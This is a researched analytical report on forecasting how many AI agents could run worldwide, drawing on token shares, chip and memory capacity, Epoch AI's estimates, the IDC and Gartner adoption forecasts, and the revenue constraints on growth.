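Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automatic software tests download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and run a million sessions of it. Token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, are a closer measure. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of the open-model tokens and Xiaomi 27.2 per cent. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users unrepresentative. Neither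 downloads nor these token shares include closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, so we can't tell from them how many of the world's agents run on the most popular model.

### How many large models there will be

The number of large models roughly indicates how many independent starting points future agents could have. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 10 models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The first such model in its data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

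For this calculation, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then compares the sizes of training runs since 2010 with the largest of their time, and adjusts the resulting pattern for the number of models expected near the top. Next it projects the number of notable models released each year, which grows by 18 per cent annually in the median scenario. Notable models include those that set a record, attract many citations or have many users. Finally it draws the projected number of models at random from the pattern of sizes and counts those above the threshold.

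The last row of the table shows what each scenario would mean for 100 million agents, if they all ran on these models and were spread evenly.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, with over a tenth of the largest run's computing | 3 | 11 | 56 |
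| Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Agents per model, for 100 million agents | 1.6 million | 430,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI tested the method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of several thresholds in 2024. The average error was five models, or 8.5 using data up to 2019. The aggressive scenario is hard to reach because training would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while forecasts for all AI data centres cluster around 100. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

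The projection doesn't count a model as new if developers made it by training an existing one further, so DeepSeek-V3 and its descendant DeepSeek-R1 count as one. It also misses less prominent models, and the true total well below the leading edge could be four or more times the projected number. The projection is therefore a poor guide to the number of specialists. It is more useful as a rough count of the large, separately trained models from which specialists could descend.

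### Half a million agents per model

If 100 million agents ran on about 200 models, each model would run an average of half a million agents. Each agent could have a different combination of tools, data and instructions, and so do a different job. But if a model misunderstands the term "hundred-year flood", every agent that relies on the model's knowledge of the term may make the same mistake. How much such shared errors reduce the value of each extra agent depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated.

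The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use the models. The chance that two agents picked at random run on the same model is the sum of the squares of the models' shares. If 200 models have equal shares, the chance is 1 in 200. If one model runs half the agents and the other 199 share the rest equally, the chance is slightly more than 1 in 4, about the same as with four equally popular models. Economists use this sum to measure how concentrated a market is, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to downloads.

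A projection of specialised agents therefore needs the number of sessions, the number of models and each model's share of the agents. It should also group fine-tuned models by their common ancestor. Suppose the number of agents grows from 1 million to 100 million while the models and their shares stay the same. Together, the agents may have access to far more private data and do far more kinds of work, but a second opinion from a randomly chosen agent will be no more likely to come from a different model.

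## How many agents the world's chips could run

Every running session takes up part of a chip, so the stock of chips puts a ceiling on the number of concurrent agents, whatever models they run on. Forecasters calculate the ceiling by multiplying three numbers:

*agents = available chips × share used for inference × agents per chip*

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, its owner sets aside 400 of them for inference, and each of those can run 20 sessions at once. The data centre can then run 8,000 agents at once. That limit falls to 4,000 if the owner moves half of the inference chips to training, or if each session uses twice as much of a chip's capacity.

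### Chips and what their owners use them for

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total capacity sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is low-precision but good enough for running most models.

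In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips. They expected the total to double about every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. But the nine-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which can grow much faster than their number. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 per cent from one quarter of 2026 to the next, while the computing power shipped doubled. The 200 million is therefore safer to read as an amount of computing power than as a number of physical chips.

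Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has to work partly from financial reports, and Nvidia's reports combine sales of the H100 and the newer H200, which have different amounts of memory.

Memory also limits how many chips manufacturers can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply by value in 2025. They can't get much more by outbidding other customers, so memory factories have to expand. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, projected that demand for this memory would grow by over 130 per cent in 2025 and over 70 per cent in 2026.

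A finished AI chip still needs a data centre, electricity and ordinary processors to run the software that agents use. Quartz reports that chatbots needed one ordinary processor for every four or eight AI chips, but that agents are pushing the ratio towards one to one, according to AMD, which sells both kinds of chip.

The share of chips used for inference is easier to change than the number of chips, because many of the chips that train a model can also run it. OpenAI's share was about 44 per cent in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, but one company's share is a poor guide to the world's. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Inference also includes answering ordinary chat questions and summarising search results, so a chip used only for inference may still run no agents.

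### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

The number of agents a chip can run depends on how the model produces text. When the council's researching agent opens a flood survey, the model first processes the whole text at once, a stage called prefill. The chip stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the session's whole cache from memory. This takes longer than the arithmetic for a single token, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

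Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One fetch can serve many sessions because they all use the same weights, so each extra session adds only its own cache to the data being moved.

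For sessions that each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the time in milliseconds to serve *B* sessions together is roughly

*t* = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*).

The 1.5*B* is the time for arithmetic and the 869 + 0.5*B* is the time for moving data. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

| Sessions on the rack | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
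|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 667,000 |

The rack can run up to about 870 sessions at once with little loss of speed in each. Beyond that, the limit is how fast the rack can do arithmetic, and every new session slows the others without adding to the total output. The number of agents per chip therefore also depends on how slow an agent may be. Epoch AI sets the minimum speed at 35 tokens a second, close to what several commercial models deliver.

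Real racks perform worse than the formula predicts. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs of a closely related version of Kimi, and the model fit best when chips were assumed to reach 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. Epoch AI also allowed for a common shortcut, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. With both adjustments, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,400 sessions at the minimum speed, or 160 per chip.

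Agents usually have much longer contexts than 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, observes that they also reuse most of the context from one step to the next. After 200 rounds of searching, the researching agent has a long history, and each new round adds perhaps a page. The chip has little new text to process, but it must keep the whole history in its cache and fetch it for each step of decoding.

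The cache for Kimi K2.6 takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a session of 8,000 tokens and about 9 gigabytes for one of 262,000. A GB300, the successor to the GB200, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and about 280 remain after it stores its share of the model's weights. That is enough for 1,000 of the short sessions but only about 30 of the long ones, and a faster processor would not change either number.

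Arithmetic remains the limit for agents that read a lot of new text at every step. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes more generally that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies substantially with the agent's task and its model's design. Any single figure for agents per chip is therefore an average over very different kinds of work.

### Dividing by a brain or by a model's running cost

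Older estimates counted only arithmetic operations and ignored memory. The simplest divided the available computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, often 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In 2022 the researcher Holden Karnofsky used brain-based figures to argue that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or whether an AI would need as many.

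The computation needed to run a model is a better divisor, because engineers can measure it. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumed that OpenAI could run copies of it on the hardware that had trained it. By his figures, training had taken about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. He estimated that producing one token takes 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the hardware could produce 3 million tokens a second. If each human-equivalent copy produced 10 tokens a second, the hardware could run 300,000 copies.

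Davidson then projected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He reasoned that a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, needs 100 times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to run. If training takes equally long, the developer needs 100 times as much hardware, which can run ten times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed in 2024 that running costs would stay roughly flat as models improved, and estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

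So far, even assuming that new models need the same computing power per token as older ones looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which is less than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Both figures are outsiders' guesses, because the designs are secret, but Davidson's method would have predicted that GPT-5 needs ten times as many operations per token as GPT-4. Overestimating the operations per token by a factor of ten means underestimating the number of agents by the same factor.

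### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI's hardware could supply. It first calculated OpenAI's daily token output in two independent ways.

One Epoch AI calculation started from OpenAI's hardware. The company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 480,000 were running models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips reached only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, so they could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. Dividing by the number of operations needed per token gave between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

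The other calculation started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens on average, and other companies' software added a quarter to that, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two calculations into a median estimate of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google reported about 35 trillion for its own models.

Converting tokens to workers is much less certain. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, each worker accounts for 240,000 tokens a day, and 19 trillion tokens correspond to about 80 million workers. Epoch AI also tried a conversion based on finished work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

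The published median, which draws on both conversions, is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how much human work a token represents, which better data on chips would not resolve. Epoch AI notes, for example, that GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than this measure of thinking would assign to a human translator.

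Epoch AI also compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the brain method, but makes a mistake. Spread over a day, 10<sup>25</sup> operations come to about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second, enough for about 116,000 brains at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 workers and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The actual ratio is about 60, so the two methods still disagree widely, but by much less than Epoch AI reports. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 or 60 million workers, which is closer to the 80 million from the conversion by thinking speed.

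The 7 million are workers, not sessions. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second, enough for about 6.3 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. If GPT-5 needed twice as many tokens per task, its output would match the work of half as many people, but the number of sessions would stay the same.

### From memory shipments to 1.9 billion agents

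Li and Bye, writing for Epoch AI a year later, started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027. They converted these into an equivalent number of GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of sessions each chip could run at once. This approach makes sense because memory limits chip production and often limits how many long sessions a chip can hold.

The estimate for today's most capable models is given as the weekly hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week and an employee works 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, and the estimate corresponds to about 33 to 167 million concurrent agents. Quoting employees instead of agents makes the estimate look about four times as large.

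A separate measurement suggests how many chips it might take to run the 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays the recorded work of coding agents to find the most agents a system can sustain while meeting set performance targets. According to the technology site Wccftech, a GB300 managed 57.5 agents per chip. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. Each of those chips would then run only one to five sessions of the most capable models. This is a rough consistency check, since the tested agents may have been more or less demanding than the ones Li and Bye had in mind.

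Li and Bye's calculation does not account for the share of chips used for inference, so their totals describe what the new hardware could run if none of it were used to train models or run experiments. They also warn that data centre construction and other practical constraints could delay when the chips come into use. On the other hand, the totals leave out chips sold before 2025, and future models may need less computing for the same work.

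Epoch AI's two estimates don't give a reliable growth rate because they differ in scope and method. The estimate of 7 million workers in 2025 covers one company's hardware and converts tokens into labour, while the estimate of 140 to 700 million covers three years of worldwide production and converts hours into labour. The 20- to 100-fold difference between them mostly reflects the change of method.

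### How fast capacity is growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a fixed unit for measuring growth, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The standard request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index accounts for arithmetic speed, the size and speed of memory, and the connections between chips.

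By this measure, all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 had 4.6 times the capacity of those sold up to a year earlier (90 per cent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The gap comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, which made up half of the peak computing power but 73 per cent of the capacity for agents. A forecast that assumed agent capacity grew as fast as computing power would have missed more than half of the year's increase.

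Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. For example, suppose capacity rises from 1 to 4.6 in a year, an addition of 3.6, and each year's addition is 3.3 times the one before. The next addition is 11.9, which brings the total to 16.5. Capacity has then grown 3.6 times in a year, down from 4.6 times the year before, and the yearly factor keeps falling towards 3.3.

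Even 3.3 may be hard to sustain, because the last change of chip generation brought an unusually large gain in capacity. In the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

The index also estimates what the hardware should be able to do rather than what companies get from it. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicted. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the number of agents would halve and the growth rate would not change. But software for older chips has had longer to mature, so those chips may come closer to their predicted capacity. In that case, actual growth was slower than 4.6-fold.

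Artificial Analysis's test points in the opposite direction. In it, the H200 sustained only 1.4 agents per chip, so the GB300's advantage was 41-fold instead of eightfold. Requiring a minimum speed for each agent can produce such a gap, because a chip that barely meets the requirement can run very few agents at once. The two comparisons use different workloads, and neither clearly represents the world's agents.

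Epoch AI's earlier study of inference capacity projected growth of 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and context length. In that projection, memory speed grew faster, at 4.1 times a year, so arithmetic speed would limit growth in the long run. Annual growth of about 3 to 3.5 times is therefore a reasonable estimate for the next year or two, but even small errors in this factor compound over several years.

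### Context length, model size and inference share

The same study estimates how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced tokens at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Dividing that rate by 35 tokens a second per session gives the number of sessions that could have been writing at the same time.

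| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Sessions, all chips on inference | Sessions, 44% on inference | Sessions, 20% on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 250 million | 110 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 75 million | 34 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 6 million | 3 million |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest, with the same chips and model. Context length makes the largest difference. An input 16 times as long reduces the number of sessions by a factor of 40. This is partly because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work of reading a text grows faster than its length.

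The bottom row is probably too low for most agents. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens afresh each time. An agent that keeps its history in the cache avoids most of that work. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for searches and other software. While one waits, the chip can generate text for another if memory has room for both caches.

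The number of agents also depends on model size, which outsiders have to infer from prices. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer charges close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 is about 3.75 times as expensive to run, and the 170 million sessions in the middle row would fall to about 46 million. The choice of model matters even more in Li and Bye's estimate, where the cheaper model allows between 11 and 57 times as many agents as the most capable ones.

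The inference share has a smaller but still substantial effect. If it were 44 per cent, as at OpenAI, Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion agents would fall to about 840 million. At 20 per cent, their conservative assumption for estimating revenue, it would fall to 380 million, or 7 to 33 million on the most capable models.

Finally, a company can run fewer agents at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the development of very advanced AI, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of its best model. Each copy would generate 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens, a second. At 35 tokens a second, the same total output would support about 19 million agents, and probably more, since chips usually produce more tokens in total when each session runs slowly.

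## How many agents would find work

Chips limit how many agents can run, but companies and consumers decide how many they want. Most published forecasts therefore start from adoption, taking the number of agents in use today and projecting it forward along an assumed growth curve.

Suppose a town has 100 shops, and four of them use an agent this year, up from two last year. If the number keeps doubling every year, it will reach 128 in five years, more than the town has. A logistic curve avoids this by including a limit. Growth starts at almost the same pace, then slows as the number approaches the limit. With only two years of data the two curves look alike, so the forecaster has to choose between them, and set the limit, largely by judgement. The limit is especially hard to set for agents, because a shop can use more than one.

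### IDC's active agents

IDC sells research and advice to technology companies. Its *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects more than a billion active agents in 2029, forty times as many as in 2025. A later IDC summary for Chinese readers puts the 2025 count at 28.6 million and extends the forecast to 2.216 billion in 2030. These figures come from IDC's own model, and neither summary explains how IDC counted the agents already in use.

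IDC's forecast includes four kinds of business agent. In-application agents come with software that a company already has, such as a customer database. Standalone agents work across several programs. Employees build custom-configured agents with little or no programming, and developers write bespoke agents from scratch. In-application agents are the most common today, but IDC expects custom-configured ones to be the most common by 2030. The forecast therefore counts agents that have been configured rather than sessions that are running, and the count can rise quickly because employees can make new agents without a programmer.

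IDC advises technology companies to prepare for the growth it forecasts, so it has an interest in them taking the forecast seriously. Baidu has an interest in the measure, "daily active agents". According to TMTPost, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, proposed it at a 2026 conference, and IDC then prepared a report on it.

IDC also expects the number of tasks agents perform to rise from 44 billion in 2025 to 415 trillion in 2030. Together with its forecast of the number of agents, this implies that the average agent would go from about four tasks a day to about 510.

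The token figures are much less believable. IDC puts the total for 2025 at 500 billion tokens, or 11 per task, about eight words. Its total for 2030 equals about 370,000 tokens per task. IDC gives the annual growth between these totals as 3,418 per cent, but the totals imply about 4,900 per cent.

In December 2025, IDC forecast that all the world's agents would use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day in 2029, a unit that combines tokens with requests to other software. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) reports that China alone was already using more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Many of those tokens probably went to chatbots, but IDC's figure for agents still looks far too low. Its forecast of the number of agents comes from the same model, so that should be treated with some caution too.

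The report that TechNode describes repeats IDC's world totals exactly, so the forecast for China is not independent confirmation. Dou's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* gives an earlier IDC forecast of over 350 million business agents in China by 2031. Working back from that figure at 135 per cent growth a year gives about 4.9 million agents in 2026, almost the same as TechNode's 4.95 million, so the two forecasts probably share a starting estimate.

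### Gartner's 150,000 agents per company

Gartner, another research and advisory firm, forecasts much faster growth for very large companies. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Global Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents in 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The number of agents would have to multiply by about 21 every year. A company with 150,000 employees would reach that level with one agent per employee.

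Infocom, a Greek technology site, reports that Gartner based the estimate on several surveys and on usage data. It gives the number as "up to" 150,000, although Gartner gave it as a minimum. Gartner published the prediction with six steps for controlling "agent sprawl", and it sells research on that subject.

According to Gartner, the 500 companies together had fewer than 7,500 agents in 2025 and will have 75 million in 2028. If the number of agents worldwide grows steadily between IDC's figures for 2026 and 2030, it will reach about 420 million in 2028. If both firms were counting the same thing, the 500 companies' share of the world's agents would rise from under 0.03 per cent to about 18 per cent in three years. More likely, Gartner's 2025 count left out many agents that IDC included, such as those that come with ordinary business software. If Gartner's 2028 figure includes them, part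 of the growth comes from a change in what Gartner counts.

Broader definitions produce even larger numbers. Gartner (2025) estimates that 3 billion connected machines can already act as customers, rising to 8 billion by 2030. These "machine customers" include virtual assistants, cars, appliances and factory equipment. A printer that can order its own ink might qualify even if it doesn't run an AI model. The 2025 figure is about a hundred times IDC's count of agents for the same year.

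### Trillions of agents by 2036

The highest forecast comes from *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, a preprint by Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025) about the load that agents will put on the internet. It predicts 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion in 2036. Two of the researchers work for the chip maker AMD and the network equipment maker Ericsson, which would both benefit from the infrastructure spending the preprint recommends.

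The main calculation multiplies the number of connected devices by an assumed number of agents per device. The number of agents, in billions, *t* years after 2026 is

*A*(*t*) = (25 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup>) × (2 × 50<sup>*t*/10</sup>).

The first bracket is the number of devices, which starts at 25 billion and grows by 5 per cent a year. The second is the number of agents per device, which rises from 2 to 100 in ten years. Their product is 50 billion agents in 2026 and about 4.1 trillion in 2036, a growth rate of about 55 per cent a year. Most of this growth comes from the 50-fold rise in agents per device, since the number of devices grows only 1.6-fold.

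The cited sources give little support for this 50-fold increase. For the claim that agents will outnumber devices, Refai-Ahmed and colleagues cite a market report on connected devices, a review of research on how companies adopt AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They also cite Ericsson's report on mobile networks for the number of agents. None of these works is about the number of agents, so the figures seem to be the researchers' own assumptions. They also define agents very broadly, including chatbots, AI built into devices, and microservices, which are small programs that each do one part of a larger application's work.

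Refai-Ahmed and colleagues also try two curves that level off at 5 trillion agents. Their logistic curve starts at 50 billion in 2026 and reaches about 1.8 trillion in 2036. The other is a Gompertz curve, which is not symmetrical. The preprint's formula for the Gompertz curve wrongly leaves out a logarithm, so it gives less than one agent in 2026 instead of 50 billion.

| Forecast | What it counts | Start | End | Growth factor per year |
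|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC and TMTPost | Active business agents, world | 28.6 million (2025) | 79.4 million (2026) | 2.8 |
| IDC and TMTPost | Active business agents, world | 79.4 million (2026) | 2.2 billion (2030) | 2.3 |
| TechNode | Active agents, China | 4.95 million (2026) | 197 million (2030) | 2.5 |
| Gartner | Agents per very large company | Under 15 (2025) | Over 150,000 (2028) | About 21 |
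| Gartner | Machines able to act as customers | 3 billion (2025) | 8 billion (2030) | 1.2 |
| Refai-Ahmed and colleagues | Agents, chatbots and microservices | 50–100 billion (2026) | 2–5 trillion (2036) | About 1.5 |

The forecasts differ even more on the present number of agents than on growth. For 2026, the preprint's figure is between 630 and 1,260 times IDC's. At a growth factor of 2.3 a year, IDC's count would take about eight years to reach the preprint's 2026 figure. The gap comes from different definitions of an agent, so more data on growth would not resolve it.

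### What companies say they use

Surveys record what companies report about their use of agents, so they are closer to observation than a model is. In December 2025, IDC reported that 40 per cent of American and 27 per cent of Chinese enterprises had put agents into production, meaning regular business use. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presents two IDC surveys of about 1,000 respondents each, from November 2025 and March 2026. In both, no more than half of the companies used agents in production across several business areas. In another survey in the same presentation, 60 per cent of companies were investing in agents for their IT departments but only 13 per cent for legal work.

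These surveys count the companies that use agents, not the agents themselves. If 40 per cent of companies use agents today, that number can grow only 2.5-fold before every company has them. IDC's forecast for 2030 is 77 times its 2025 count, so the average company using agents would need about 31 times as many as now. Most of the forecast growth therefore has to come from companies using more agents each, and surveys that ask only whether a company uses any can't show how likely that is.

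Companies may also give up on agents they have tried. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of projects to build or introduce agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. It is too early to say whether this was right, but the number of agents could grow rapidly even if it was. If a company has 100 projects of similar size, cancels 40 and doubles the number of agents in the other 60, it ends up with more agents than before.

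Gartner is now better known for its high forecast than for its warning. According to Infocom, Gartner's 2026 view is more optimistic than other surveys, which report high failure rates for generative AI tools. Gartner analyst Max Goss still expects some agent tools to fail even with safeguards. He thinks agents have been most useful so far in customer service and data analysis, and expects slower adoption in finance and healthcare, where regulation is strict.

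### Whether demand would fill the chips

IDC's forecast can't be compared directly with the capacity of the world's chips, because an active agent may run for a few seconds a day or around the clock. The number of tasks gives a rough conversion. If each of IDC's 2.2 billion agents does 510 tasks a day in 2030, about 130 million sessions will be running at any moment if a task takes ten seconds, and about 790 million if it takes a minute. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced by 2027 could run between 33 and 167 million agents on the most capable models, or 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Depending on the length of a task and the choice of model, IDC's agents could leave most of that hardware idle or need several times as much.

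Token use is a more direct measure of demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its estimate of supply, which grows about 3.4-fold a year, with several indicators of demand. The number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, as had the total for all providers, which the research firm Exponential View put at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. If supply and demand keep growing at these rates, the ratio of demand to supply will rise about 2.9-fold a year. Even if demand were now a tenth of capacity, it would reach capacity in a little over two years.

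Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use if many more of them worked like the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from the open model Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey about 47 per cent of developers used AI every day. If all the daily users worked at the Meta rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, and at the Apple rate they would need about 4 billion.

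At 35 tokens a second per session, that is between 6 million and 114 million concurrent agents for software engineering alone. The upper figure is well within Li and Bye's range for the most capable models, but it assumes that every engineer who uses AI daily spends as much as Apple's limit allows. The lower figure is more realistic for the near future, and is equivalent to each of these engineers running one agent for about eight hours a day.

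Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in these indicators. A token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens came from each. Prices also changed during the period, and lower prices attract uses that were too expensive before. If users switch to smaller models as these improve, the number of tokens can grow tenfold while the computation needed grows much less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes articles of this kind as the informal views of individual authors.

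There are other signs of a shortage. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models off-peak. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply.

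Demand for chips is weaker evidence than limits on customers' use. AI companies buy chips to train models as well as to run them, and they order based on what they expect to sell later. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending shows that both companies expect a great deal of work for their models, but it may not materialise.

### Revenue as a check

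Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the planned hardware's computing power would serve paying customers, at the prices that software developers currently pay for tokens. In their main estimate, this would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading AI companies' revenue has recently been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore warn that the new hardware could produce a glut of agents.

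If revenue grows fivefold a year and reaches $1 trillion at the end of 2027, it would be about $130 billion a year in October 2026, when Li and Bye published their estimate. From there, it would have to grow about 11-fold a year to reach $2.6 trillion by the end of 2027, or about 19-fold a year to reach $5.3 trillion.

IDC's spending forecast makes such growth look unlikely. According to BizTechReports' *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), IDC expects companies worldwide to spend $940 billion on AI of every kind in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2029. Even the lower of Li and Bye's two revenue figures exceeds the 2029 forecast. Consumers also pay for AI, but they would have to spend an enormous amount to make up the difference.

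Every agent could still be busy even if revenue fell short. If prices fell to between a fifth and two-fifths of their current level, the same amount of work would bring in about $1 trillion. Prices per token may already be falling fast. If token use grows tenfold a year and revenue fivefold, average revenue per token halves every year, although the two growth rates come from different sets of companies.

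Epoch AI's prediction of a shortage and Li and Bye's warning of a glut can therefore both be right. Scarce chips can limit customers in 2026, and companies can still have more capacity in late 2027 than they can sell at today's prices. Once a company has paid for its chips, it will usually rent them out for less rather than leave them unused, so low prices would reduce orders for the next generation of chips more than they would reduce use of existing ones. Revenue is thus a better guide to how fast the number of agents can grow after 2027 than to how many will run on the hardware already on order.

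### Companions, assistants and other digital minds

Business forecasts mostly leave out agents that people use for companionship, help at home or entertainment. Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes them in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, but counts only AI systems that might seem to deserve moral consideration. He calls these systems digital minds, without claiming that they would be conscious.

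Shiller looks for five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system doesn't need all five. For some of his analyses, he gives each trait 1 to 3 points, squares the total and divides by 225, for a maximum of 100 per cent. A coding subagent might get 3 points each for intelligence and for acting in its environment but only 1 for each of the others, for a total of 9 and a score of 36 per cent. A virtual friend that remembers its user and has a personality might total 13 points and score 75 per cent.

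The main estimate starts from demand. Shiller lists the ways in which people and organisations might use digital minds, predicts how many will adopt each use, and adds up the results. In an invented example, if 10 per cent of 8 billion people each had one virtual friend, that use would contribute 800 million digital minds. Shiller counts the friends as users see them, so a single model on one group of chips that talks to a hundred people as a hundred different friends counts as a hundred digital minds.

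As a second estimate, Shiller projects the total computing power of AI chips and considers what share might go to digital minds. Together, the two approaches suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His 95 per cent interval covers several orders of magnitude, and he gives the likely range as millions to tens of billions.

In the median case, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Their number depends heavily on whether people feel comfortable with AI that behaves like a person, and it is limited by the number of people, since each person has time for only a few companions. Digital minds that replace office workers or take part in simulations have no such limit. They account for much of the average across all scenarios, because their numbers become extremely large in a few unlikely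 ones.

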